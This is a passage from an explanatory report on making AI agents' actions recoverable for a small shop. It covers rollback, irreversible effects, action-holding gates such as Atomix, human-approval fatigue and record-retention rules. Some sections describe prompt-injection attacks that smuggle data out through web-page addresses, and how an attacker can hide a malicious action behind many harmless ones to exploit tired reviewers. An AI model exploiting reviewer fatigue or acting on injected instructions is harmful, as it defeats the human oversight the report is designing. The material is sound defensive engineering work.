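Wang and colleagues repair memory in this selective way by removing the faulty memories, tracing what used them, and having the agent redo only the affected steps that matter for its answer. In 150 test cases with known faults, the agent then answered correctly in 85.3%, compared with 77.3% when a model decided what to repair. The selective method also kept every good memory. But when they asked the same question again in a new session, 26.6% of the repaired cases failed, compared with 12.1% when a model decided what to repair. Redoing nearly every step cut the failure rate to 7.1%, but took 24 model calls per case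 instead of 5.7. So even if the agent's first answer after a repair is right, the shop should ask it for the helmet's price again in a new conversation.

### When memory and the world go back to different points

Rewinding only an agent's memory can make it repeat an action. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated bank by restoring an agent ten times to a point before a payment it had already made. The agent paid again every time, whereas it never paid twice in ten runs without a restoration. The restored agent had no memory of the payment, and its new request carried a different reference, so the bank could not recognize the repeat.

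As with a crash, changing the order in which the agent pays and saves its progress doesn't solve this, so *Safe to Resume?* (2026) recommends safeguards such as a lasting record of effects. The shop's main log can serve as that record if rewinding the agent doesn't change the log. Before a restored agent acts, the tool program should give it a list of what the agent did after the restored point. As another safeguard, *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) simulates calls with real consequences during a replay so that none takes effect twice.

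Sometimes it helps to restore an earlier state of the environment while letting the agent remember what it learned. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that can request such a rollback and keep a lesson about what went wrong, which should make it less likely to repeat the mistake. But if the agent also remembers the undone work as finished, it may tell a customer about a refund that the rollback reversed. Its notes should therefore separate lessons from claims about the current state, which it should check again after the rollback.

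When several agents work together, undoing one agent's work can also revert the work of others. Zheng and colleagues list a report of this from Cursor users. Each agent's changes need their own entries in the log so that the shop can reverse them separately.

### A recovery drill

The shop can't rely on published recovery rates, because the works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* report none. The survey estimates that 27 of the 435 works have a rollback mechanism, but two people who independently classified a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as having rollback. The count also combines restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing effects in the outside world. Undoing outside effects is the hardest of the three and, according to the survey, rarer than the total suggests.

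So the shop has to run its own recovery test, in a copy of its systems with test payment cards and no outgoing email. One person plants the wrong price, creates the orders, the refund and the report, and adds unrelated changes and the later sale. That person writes down the correct final state but doesn't show it to the people making the correction. While they work, someone else keeps editing records, including one they are about to correct. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments did not cover such simultaneous edits.

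| What the drill tests | When the shop passes |
|---|---|
| Finding the mistake | The team finds the wrong price and all five dependents |
| Removing its effects | Order 1 gets a $27 refund, order 3 costs $69, and nobody gets money twice |
| Preserving later work | The helmet still costs $60, and every unrelated change is still there |
| Handling a conflict | The tool refuses to overwrite the record that someone has just edited, and alerts a person |
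| Keeping the history | The log still holds the $96 and can reproduce the tax report as filed |
| Surviving a crash | After someone stops the correction halfway and restarts it, each refund appears only once in the test card company's records |
| Correcting the agent's memory | In a new conversation, the agent quotes $60 and knows that the $96 was a mistake |
| Having the authority | The team needs no password or permission beyond what it would have in an emergency |
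| Finishing in time | The correction takes no longer than the limit that the shop set beforehand |

The shop should report separately whether the mistake was removed and whether later work was preserved, because an average could hide a failure in either. Restoring a full snapshot can remove the mistake but lose later work, while a guard that refuses every correction keeps the later work but leaves the mistake in place.

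If the team restores the price but loses a later change, the agent's price tool should not be classed as R1, which lets an agent act without asking. The shop should require a person to approve price changes until it has fixed the tool, rerun the drill and passed it.

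## Actions that cannot be undone, and how to hold them back

The shop's recovery drill sends no real email because the team could not take one back. Restorations, reversals and compensating actions all begin after a mistake. They cannot correct some effects, so the shop has to prevent those effects.

### Effects that no later action removes

| Kind of effect | Example | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
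| Information reaches someone | The agent emails one customer's home address to another | The address is no longer private |
| Someone reads a message | The agent accuses an honest customer of fraud | An apology doesn't erase the accusation |
| Others act on what they were told | The agent promises a bicycle by Friday, and the customer sells the old one | The shop can't cancel a sale between two other people |
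| A payment to a stranger settles | The agent pays a fake supplier's invoice, and the fraudster withdraws the money | The money |
| The only copy or key is gone | The agent deletes the only key to an encrypted archive | Everything in the archive |
| A physical act | The agent has a machine cut a frame tube too short | The tube |
| Harm to a person | The agent says a cracked fork is safe to ride, and the rider crashes | The rider's health |
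| A deadline passes | The agent files an insurance claim a day late | The right to claim |

Better storage would help with only one of these, the lost key. If the shop keeps a second copy, losing the first is only a nuisance. In the other cases, the effect is outside the shop's systems, so restoring saved data cannot reverse it.

People also call actions irreversible when reversing them is only expensive or needs someone's consent. A carrier may return a misdirected parcel for a fee, and a customer may agree to repay a mistaken refund. To identify truly irreversible actions, the shop can ask what would still be lost if it had unlimited money and everyone cooperated. It would recover both the parcel and the refund, so Waghmare and Sufi's R2 or R3 fits. The customer whose address was leaked would still have lost their privacy, so the leak is R4. The payment to the fraudster is reversible by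 this test because the fraudster could return the money, but the shop should still treat such payments as irreversible because it can't count on that.

Even when an effect is permanent, the shop can sometimes limit the harm. Zhong and colleagues point out that "a leaked credential cannot be unread". The shop can still change the password so that the leaked one no longer works, although this doesn't undo any copying an intruder did before the change.

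Irreversible tool calls seem to be rare overall. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The model classified each call in isolation, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering. A shop's agent that writes to customers all day will have a larger share of irreversible calls.

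### Why a computer can't take back its output

Computer scientists knew about this limit long before AI agents. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain it in *A survey of rollback-recovery protocols in message-passing systems* (2002), which covers programs that run on several computers and regularly save their state. A computer that fails restarts from its last saved state. If it saved that state before sending a message, the receiving computer may also have to return to an earlier state. Otherwise, the receiver would have a record of a message that the sender has no record of sending. This works because both computers can go back.

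Restoring a computer to an earlier state doesn't undo what it has already done in the outside world. A printer can't remove a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has paid out. Suppose a cash machine pays out $100 and its computer crashes before saving the withdrawal. After the restart, the account has its old balance, and the customer can withdraw the same $100 again. So before paying, the computer has to make sure it can recover the state in which it decided to pay, whatever fails later. Researchers call this the output commit problem. Solving it can delay each output while the computer saves what it needs. The computer also has to save what it receives from outside, because a customer may not be there to type the request again.

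The shop's tool program already follows this rule, since it records "refund requested" in the log before it calls the card company. But the rule protects only against crashes. If an agent decides to send the wrong email, the log will record that decision without preventing it.

The shop therefore also has to ask whether anyone will want to reverse the decision. Nobody can be certain, but the answer is often clearer a few minutes later, after another step has failed, a colleague has read the draft or the agent has noticed a contradiction. Holding back the output gives the shop time to learn more.

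### Ways to hold an action back

The simplest way to hold back a message is to have the agent draft it and let a person send it. Until then, anyone can correct the draft. For bulk actions, a preview also lets a person catch mistakes before the action runs. For example, "Send to 4,120 customers" can reveal a mistake in the recipient list that the text of the email would not.

A delay lets the action go ahead unless someone objects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running routine reversible actions at once, giving the user a brief window (such as 30 seconds) to cancel medium-risk ones, and requiring approval for irreversible ones. Thirty seconds is enough only if the user is watching the screen, so it would not help a shop whose agent answers customers overnight. The agent can also use the delay to reconsider. Several models in the AGENTABSTAIN tests pointed out a contradiction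 only after acting, and a delay might have let them withdraw the request.

Programmers use an outbox to keep a message consistent with the data it describes. When the agent cancels an order, the tool program marks the order as cancelled and adds the customer's email to a table of outgoing messages, both in one database transaction. If the transaction fails, the database saves neither the cancellation nor the email. A separate program sends the messages and marks each one as sent. If it crashes after sending an email but before marking it, it will send the email again, so each message needs an idempotency key that the mail service recognizes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) calls the outbox the closest equivalent in production to its own gate for irreversible actions.

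Try-confirm-cancel needs help from the companies the agent deals with. In the "try" step, each company reserves something without selling it. If every reservation succeeds, the agent confirms them all. Otherwise, it cancels them. On the trip where no car was available, the agent would have held a seat and a room, then released both when it couldn't get a car, which would have saved the traveller the $60 cancellation fee. The drawbacks are that not every company offers holds, holds expire, and nobody else can book a held room.

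A cap limits the damage from mistakes that get through. The shop already limits the refunds the agent may issue alone to $20 each, and it can similarly cap irreversible actions. If the agent may send 20 emails an hour and someone checks them every four hours, a fault can produce at most 80 wrong emails before anyone looks. But a single email can have the whole customer list attached, so the shop should also limit what an email may contain.

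Human approval is the last resort because people's attention is limited. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends first applying rules that forbid dangerous actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and asking a person about the rest. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and by whether anyone can undo them. Archiving every customer at once, for example, is reversible but would stop the business for a morning, so a person should decide.

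### How Atomix decides when to release an email

Atomix, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, combines several of these methods. A developer groups related calls, such as three bookings and the email that confirms them, into a transaction and assigns each tool to a class.

| Class | Example | When the agent calls the tool | If the transaction succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
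| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | Reserving a hotel room | The call runs at once | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels the reservation |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Atomix holds the change | Atomix writes the file | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | Atomix holds the call and tells the agent that it is queued | Atomix sends the email | Atomix discards the email |

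Atomix also has an optional class for services that accept idempotency keys, as some payment services do. It runs calls in this class immediately, as it does reversible ones. The shop should not use this class for refunds, because a key that prevents duplicate refunds would not stop or reverse a mistaken one.

A transaction goes through four stages:

1. The agent makes its calls, and Atomix records what each one reads and what it changes or would change.
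2. When no call is still running, the program that manages the agent seals the transaction. If the agent then tries to add anything, Atomix cancels the whole transaction.
3. Atomix checks that no earlier work could still affect the transaction.
4. Atomix either commits, which releases the held calls and makes the rest final, or aborts, which discards the held calls and reverses the others, latest first.

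The check in stage 3 matters when several agents or employees work on the same records. Each transaction *T* has a number, *e*(*T*), which gives its place in the order of work. Each resource *r*, such as a customer's order, has a counter called a frontier. The frontier may reach a number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches *r* has finished. *T* may commit only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*)

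where *R*(*T*) contains everything that *T* read or would change. The frontier waits only for lower numbers, so no transaction waits for itself.

Suppose an employee starts to cancel order 812 in transaction 7. The agent then reads the order in transaction 8 and queues an email saying that the order will ship tomorrow. While transaction 7 is unfinished, the frontier for order 812 can't go past 7, so the email from transaction 8 waits. When transaction 7 finishes, the frontier moves to 8. Atomix then detects that the order has changed since the agent read it, discards the email and has the agent start again. An outbox alone would have sent the email as soon as the agent's transaction was complete.

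These checks don't cover the content of the email, but a developer can add a final check before the commit. In tests with invalid content, Atomix committed all 22 attempts without this check and none with it. The agent also gets no real reply from a held call, so a task that needs the recipient's answer has to continue in a new transaction.

### What the gate prevented

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with a workflow that had to be abandoned after the agent asked to send an email. They ran it 100 times for each of five causes: a tool failed, the agent dropped one of several alternative plans, its information was out of date, a final check rejected the work, or a call timed out. They counted an email as invalid if it belonged to abandoned work.

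| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel, adapted to email | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback, adapted to email | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class | 300 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

In another 500 runs where the work succeeded, every method sent every email, so Atomix did not achieve zero leaks by blocking everything. Compensation alone leaked an email for every cause except the rejected check, because the email had already been sent and could not be recalled. Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state after a failure and reruns the steps, leaked an email whenever a tool failed or a call timed out, because the rerun sent the email again.

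Two other methods also reached zero leaks, so Atomix's advantage over them is mainly convenience. By the researchers' count, a developer writes about 17 lines of code to connect a tool to Atomix, compared with 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the method with locks. The 300 leaks from one wrong label matter more to the shop, because they show that the gate depends on correct classification. Atomix also can't hold back a call that bypasses it, such as one made from a shell.

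The gate made little difference to recovery from ordinary failures. The researchers gave agents tasks from three sets of tests and made each tool call fail with 30% probability. A run counted only if it completed the task and left no duplicates or half-finished changes.

| Test set | Atomix | Checkpoint replay | Next best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, customer service for a shop | 57% | 53% | 7% |
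| WebArena, tasks on websites | 57% | 53% | 48% |
| OSWorld, tasks on a desktop computer | 37% | 37% | 32% |

On τ-bench, the difference was 17 successes against 16 in 30 tasks. In 114 runs with a 10% failure rate, it was 67 against 61, which chance could easily explain. So a shop whose agent does nothing irreversible could use checkpoint replay and skip the gate.

The difference grew in a simulation where four agents changed two orders and then sent confirmations. When the failure rate was 30%, 65% of Atomix runs left no conflicts, duplicates or invalid confirmations, compared with 25% of runs with checkpoint replay. Three other methods reached 62% or 63%, but one made agents wait for each other and another kept rejecting their work. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote all the rival methods themselves, so the established products might do better.

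### Why two irreversible actions can't be tied together

Suppose the agent has to refund a customer and send an email saying the money is on its way. If the email goes first and the card company then rejects the refund, the shop has made a false promise. If the refund goes first and the email fails, the customer gets money without an explanation. Sending both requests at the same time doesn't help, because one can still succeed while the other fails. Atomix can hold both until everything else is ready, but it has to release them one after the other.

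Cooperating computers can avoid completing only part of a shared task by using a method called two-phase commit. A coordinator tells every participant to prepare, and a participant that replies "prepared" must remain able to either complete its part or drop it. The coordinator gives the order to complete only after every participant has replied "prepared". If any reply doesn't arrive in time, all participants drop the work.

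This needs a state in which a participant has promised to act but hasn't acted yet. An ordinary mail server has no such state for an email, and most companies' services don't offer one to an outsider's agent. The shop can't add one with its own software, because the promise has to come from whoever performs the action.

Companies also have a reason not to offer it. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* points out that if the coordinator fails after everyone has prepared, the participants can't tell whether to complete the work or drop it, so they must wait until someone repairs the coordinator. A card company would not want to keep money on hold because a stranger's agent had crashed. Try-confirm-cancel reservations avoid this wait by expiring, but then one company may confirm just before another's hold runs out.

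The shop should therefore choose the order that does less harm if the agent gets only halfway. The refund should go first, because the tool program can retry the email later, and a late email is better than one promising a refund that then fails. If retries keep failing, Atomix stops and records which actions went out and which did not, so that a person can finish the job.

### How often a gate has to ask

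Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many questions a gate would trigger by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of them, an attacker had hidden instructions in something the agent read, such as an email or a web page (prompt injection). The other 1,209 runs were harmless. The replay counted the calls at which each rule would have triggered a question, but nobody answered the questions.

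The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action that carried it out.

| Rule | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Questions in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the most severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ask according to recovery class, and about outgoing data | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treat opening a web page as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

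The class-based gate held 11 more attack actions than the simple rule about changes, with only nine more questions. All 11 came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, and the gate did no better than the simple rule without its treatment of web pages. Opening a page can leak private data even though it looks like reading, because an attacker can have the agent put the data into the page's address and then collect it from the website's records. So once the agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could carry data out as R4, unless the recipient is on an approved list.

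The classes did not reduce the number of questions. The gate would have triggered a question for about 22% of the calls in the harmless runs, far more than the 0.8% that Anthropic judged irreversible. The share is high because the gate covers every call classed R2 or higher, and customers mostly contact a shop to get something changed. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question. The replay gave the agent no budget for compensable actions, so a cap like the shop's might remove some questions, but Waghmare and Sufi did not measure this.

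In the runs that simulated a shop, the gate would have produced 776 questions in 456 conversations, or 1.7 per conversation. At that rate, a shop with 100 conversations a day would have to answer 170 questions.

### Whether people notice the dangerous request

Asking a person for approval helps only if they say no when they should. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

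The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved the command, since five out of six did so even at the start. Anthropic was promoting an alternative to these prompts. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic's users still approve 97% of real permission prompts, though most of those are probably harmless.

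*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found similar habits. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Anthropic had earlier found that new users of its coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising it. Interrupting works for a long series of file edits, but an email is sent before anyone can react.

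Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to ask whether a gate can ask too often. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* requests and then tires. After ℓ requests, the chance of a correct decision is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

If *C* is 25, the reviewer is right 80% of the time after 35 requests and 20% after 65. Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge.

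| Requests before the reviewer tires | Share of actions to ask about for the best result | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking the reviewer about every action was always worse than skipping the ones that looked safest. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's tiredness. When the gate sent 88% of routine actions for review, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval. When it sent 26%, the reviewer stayed alert until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. These results follow from the formula, which Turan assumed and did not fit to real people, so the percentages are a poor guide to how any actual reviewer would behave. It is plausible, though, that reviewers become less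 careful as requests add up, given what happened to Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts.

A better prompt can help more than a rested reviewer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The request sounds fine, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

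| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

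Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence seems to help further, but with 20 volunteers per version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best version, volunteers let through a quarter of the unsafe requests, and every other request they saw was unsafe. A shop's employee might see one unsafe request a month and would probably be less alert.

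For the shop, a prompt that says "Send email to ben@example.com?" is close to useless. A better one is "This sends Ana Ruiz's address and order history to Ben Cole, a different customer. Nobody can recall it." The tool program should write this prompt from the log and the email, because an agent that has misunderstood the task would describe the action wrongly. The prompt's last sentence follows *Let the Agent Do It?*, which suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from the action, with stronger warnings where recovery is difficult or impossible.

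At 33 seconds each, 170 questions a day would take an employee about an hour and a half. Short prompts would halve that time, but people would approve more of the unsafe requests. The shop would do better to ask less often, by using caps, fixed email templates and the correction tools that make many actions safe to run without asking.

It could also ask about larger units of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists systems that ask for approval of a whole plan, or of a finished set of changes, instead of each step. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect a preference rather than a fear of harm, but they show that people read the plans. Approving a plan can't replace the check on an irreversible step, though, because a step such as "email the customer"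 doesn't include the text of the email.

### When waiting does the harm

Holding an action back can do harm even when the reviewer makes the right decision. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic introduced automatic approvals because the agent kept stopping to ask, so users could not start a large task and walk away. For a shop, a delay can do worse than waste time. An email warning owners of a dangerous fault in their helmets cannot be unsent and may embarrass the shop, but each hour it waits for approval is another hour in which someone may ride with a faulty helmet. A missed deadline is also irreversible, and in this case the approval gate would cause it.

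In Atomix, an agent that hangs can stop a frontier from advancing. Every later email about the same order then waits until the program managing the agents stops waiting for that agent. In a test where the frontier never advanced, all 200 transactions stayed blocked. Skipping the wait doesn't solve the problem, because all 200 committed in the wrong order when the frontier advanced too early.

Every held action therefore needs a time limit. Designers should decide in advance what happens when it runs out, based on whether acting wrongly or not acting would do more harm.

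| Action | How the shop holds it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping notice from a fixed template | An outbox, until the database has saved the change to the order | The notice goes out, because it needs no approval |
| Ordinary email in the agent's own words | A ten-minute delay | The email goes out |
| Email with an attachment or another customer's details | A person's approval | The email stays in the queue, and after two hours the customer gets a standard message that the answer will take longer |
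| Public reply to a review | A draft | It stays a draft |
| Refund above $20 | A person's approval | After one working day, the request goes to a second person |
| Warning about a dangerous product | A person's approval of the wording | After 30 minutes, the tool program sends a standard warning that the manager approved beforehand |

An approval can also go out of date while the action waits. If a manager approves a $54 refund at nine and the customer cancels the return at ten, the refund should not go out at eleven. The tool program should tie each approval to the exact amount, recipient and version of the order that the manager saw. If any of these has changed by the time the action is due, the program should cancel the approval and ask again.

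## How long records must be kept, and in what form

The shop's log now contains refunds, corrections and managers' approvals. Many of these are business records, and the law sets how long a business must keep them and how it may change them. The rules vary by country and industry, and most were written before AI agents existed.

| Rules | Records they cover | Minimum period | Changes to a record |
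|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 (US brokerages) | Trades, accounts and business messages | Mostly three or six years | Either impossible, or the firm can recreate the original |
| 21 CFR 11.10(e) (US medicine and drug development) | Electronic records that other health rules require | As long as the underlying record | Must not obscure earlier entries |
| German Commercial Code and Fiscal Code | Books, vouchers and business letters | Ten, eight and six years | The original content must remain identifiable |
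| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Logs of high-risk AI systems | Six months | No specific rule |

None of these requires event sourcing. A database that saves the old version of every changed row could satisfy all four on this point, and an event log with correction records does so easily because it never loses an original. The harder requirements concern who can access the records, in what format, and which person is responsible for them.

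### Write-once storage at US brokerages

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets. Its Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. The shop isn't a broker-dealer, but the rule is unusually precise about electronic records.

The current eCFR text of *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires a firm to keep its ledgers and daily lists of trades for six years and its business messages for three. Records must be easily accessible for the first two years. Some periods start later, such as the one for the terms of a customer's account, which the firm must keep until six years after the account closes. FINRA, the industry's own regulator, sets a six-year default in *4511. General Requirements* for records under its rules that have no stated period.

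Suppose a brokerage's agent buys 100 shares for a customer and emails the customer about it. The firm must keep the entry in its list of trades for six years and the email for three. The rule on messages includes "any approvals thereof", so if an employee approved the email before it was sent, the firm must keep the approval too.

The SEC's 1997 rules for electronic storage allowed only formats that nobody can rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" or WORM. The SEC had optical disks in mind. In 2003 it accepted combinations of hardware and software that prevent changes during the retention period, and in 2019 it accepted software alone. Amazon's S3 storage has a feature of this kind called Object Lock. In its strictest mode, even the account's owner can't delete a file or shorten its retention period. This protects records from a careless agent, but it also means that a firm that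 enters 60 years instead of six can't correct the mistake.

In write-once storage, the only way to correct a record is to add another, as bookkeepers do. The shop's log would not meet this standard, because an administrator can still change it.

Many brokerages disliked the requirement. According to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), some ran a write-once system only to comply. It held static snapshots that were hard to search, so SEC examiners usually took records from the systems the firms used every day. The examiners would turn to the write-once copy if they suspected someone had altered a record.

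### The audit-trail alternative

Since 2023, a firm has been able to replace write-once storage with a system that records every change and can recreate the original of a modified or deleted record. It can also use both, for instance by keeping emails in write-once storage and trades in its ordinary database.

Some trade groups had asked for a looser rule that required only "appropriate systems and controls", like the one for commodity futures. The SEC refused because such a rule sets no specific result that an examiner can test. An examiner can easily test whether a system can reproduce an original record. The shop can do the same by changing one record in a copy of the system, deleting another, and having a colleague reproduce both originals from the log.

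The rule lists four things that the audit trail must include. The shop's event fields cover most of them.

| Required content | Event fields that supply it | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| All modifications and deletions of the record or any part of it | Inputs, prior value, corrected event | Changes that bypass the tool program |
| The date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record | Time | Nothing, if the tool program sets the time |
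| The identity of the individual who did so, "if applicable" | Actor, authority | The person behind a shared account |
| Anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original | Identifier, result, prior value | The full contents of a deleted record, if the event holds only its number |

A hash chain helps with authenticity but not with recreation, because nobody can work out the original from its hash.

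The words "if applicable" matter most for agents. The SEC first proposed that every entry identify an individual. A commenter objected that the actor is often "an automated system or process rather than a natural person", and the SEC changed the text. It explained that the time requirement covers both automated and human actions, and that a unique identifier can replace a person's name. A trade that an agent enters by itself therefore still needs a time-stamped entry.

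The SEC also limited the trail to final records. A brokerage's list of trades may change hundreds of times a day, but the rule requires only the finished daily list, so the trail starts there. An event log that keeps all of an agent's drafts and failed attempts goes further. The extra events can help explain a mistake, but the firm also has more to store and search.

### Medical records and German books

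The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules known as Part 11 cover electronic records that the agency's other regulations require, such as drug trial results. Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail and prohibits changes that obscure earlier entries. On paper, a researcher draws a single line through a wrong number so that it stays legible, then initials and dates the correction. If an agent copies a blood pressure of 128 as 182, the system should likewise show 128 as the current value and keep the 182 where an inspector can find it.

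The audit trail must last at least as long as the record it describes, and that period may be unknown at first. A doctor who runs a drug trial generally keeps the records until two years after the FDA approves the drug for the condition studied. The system therefore has to calculate the expiry date for an event from such a trial once the approval arrives, instead of fixing it when the event is recorded. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it intended to use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, though the records must still satisfy its other regulations.

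German law covers far more businesses. Section 239 of the Commercial Code and section 146 of the Fiscal Code forbid changing an entry so that its original content can no longer be identified. They also forbid changes that leave it unclear whether an entry is original or came later. A table that held both 450 and 540 for the same sale, without showing which came first, would preserve the original but break the second rule. An event's sequence number and recording time prevent this uncertainty.

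A business must keep its books for ten years and its business letters for six. Vouchers, the documents that support an entry, must be kept for eight years (ten until 2025). Each period starts at the end of a calendar year, and tax records must be kept longer if they still matter for an open assessment. Tax inspectors may examine electronic records by computer, so a printout of the log is not enough.

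### The EU AI Act's logs

The EU AI Act is the only one of the four written for AI, and its logging requirements are the least demanding. They apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that the EU already regulates under the laws listed in Annex I. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or judging whether a person can repay a loan. An agent that answers customers and issues refunds probably falls into neither group, but it could become high-risk if the shop let it decide who may pay in instalments.

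artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the main duty: a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor how the system works. Providers, which develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. Article 26(6) gives the same minimum to deployers, the organizations that use the systems, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*.

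Article 12 prescribes minimum contents for the records, such as the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Providers of other high-risk systems have to decide which events are relevant, though BAUER GROUP presents the list as if it applied to them too. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a guide to what the records can contain.

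These articles don't require a log to be unalterable, to keep earlier values or to link corrections to mistakes. A text file that an administrator can edit might therefore meet the logging duty, though it would be poor evidence in a dispute.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for products in Annex I follow on 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

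A system already in use when its rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Agents change often, so few are likely to keep the exemption for long. The provider's lawyers will have to judge whether replacing the model but keeping the same tools counts as a significant design change.

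### What regulators have said about agents

FINRA has addressed records made by agents more directly than the AI Act does, but it has added no new duties. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) states that FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The report suggests that firms might store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. It adds that when agents carry out tasks with many steps, the outcomes can be hard to trace, and that firms may consider "how to track agent actions and decisions".

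FINRA returned to the subject on 27 January 2026, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert described six kinds of agent that brokerages were starting to explore, including some that execute trades. The post ends with a statement that it creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones.

A brokerage therefore has to keep something its agent reads or writes only if it belongs to a category that the rules already cover. The rules cover an email to a customer but probably not the agent's private notes on how to word it. However, a firm that deletes those notes may be unable to explain the email later. Storing the model version costs almost nothing, so firms should do it whether or not a rule requires it.

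### Where an event log falls short

Even a complete set of events would leave a brokerage with work to do under Rule 17a-4.

Regulators must be able to get the records if the firm fails to provide them. The firm therefore files a written promise from a senior manager, or an outside person with access to the system, to supply them in that case, and an AI agent can't fill this role.

A cloud company that stores a brokerage's records must make its own commitment. A lighter version requires it only to help regulators and not obstruct them. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that this version is available only if the brokerage can reach its records without the company's help. A brokerage that has to ask the company to transfer or decrypt them doesn't qualify. Many agent services keep session logs on their own servers, so a brokerage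 should copy any required records into a log it controls.

The firm must also be able to export a record and its audit trail in two forms, one that a person can read and one that common software can open. A raw event log has thousands of lines about different orders, so an examiner who asks about one order needs a projection of that order, followed by its changes in sequence. The firm also has to keep the functions that convert old event formats for as long as it keeps events in those formats. A German business may have to produce an event from 2026 in 2037, long after the programmer who designed its format has left.

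The system must automatically check that it stores records completely and accurately, and it needs a backup or an equivalent safeguard. Comparing each stored event with what the tool program sent would catch a damaged entry but would miss a trade that bypassed the program.

Naming a responsible person is the least settled problem. The audit trail must include an individual's identity only "if applicable", but other rules are stricter. Rule 17a-3, which lists the records a brokerage must make, requires the record of a customer's order to identify any employee responsible for the account. Under the FDA's Part 11, each electronic signature belongs to one individual, so an agent can enter a result but can't sign for the doctor.

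The shop's actor field identifies what acted but not who is responsible for the action. The shop should add the person who approved the action. If nobody did, the event should include whoever was in charge of the agent at the time, which the tool program can look up in a staff list.

### How long the shop keeps a refund

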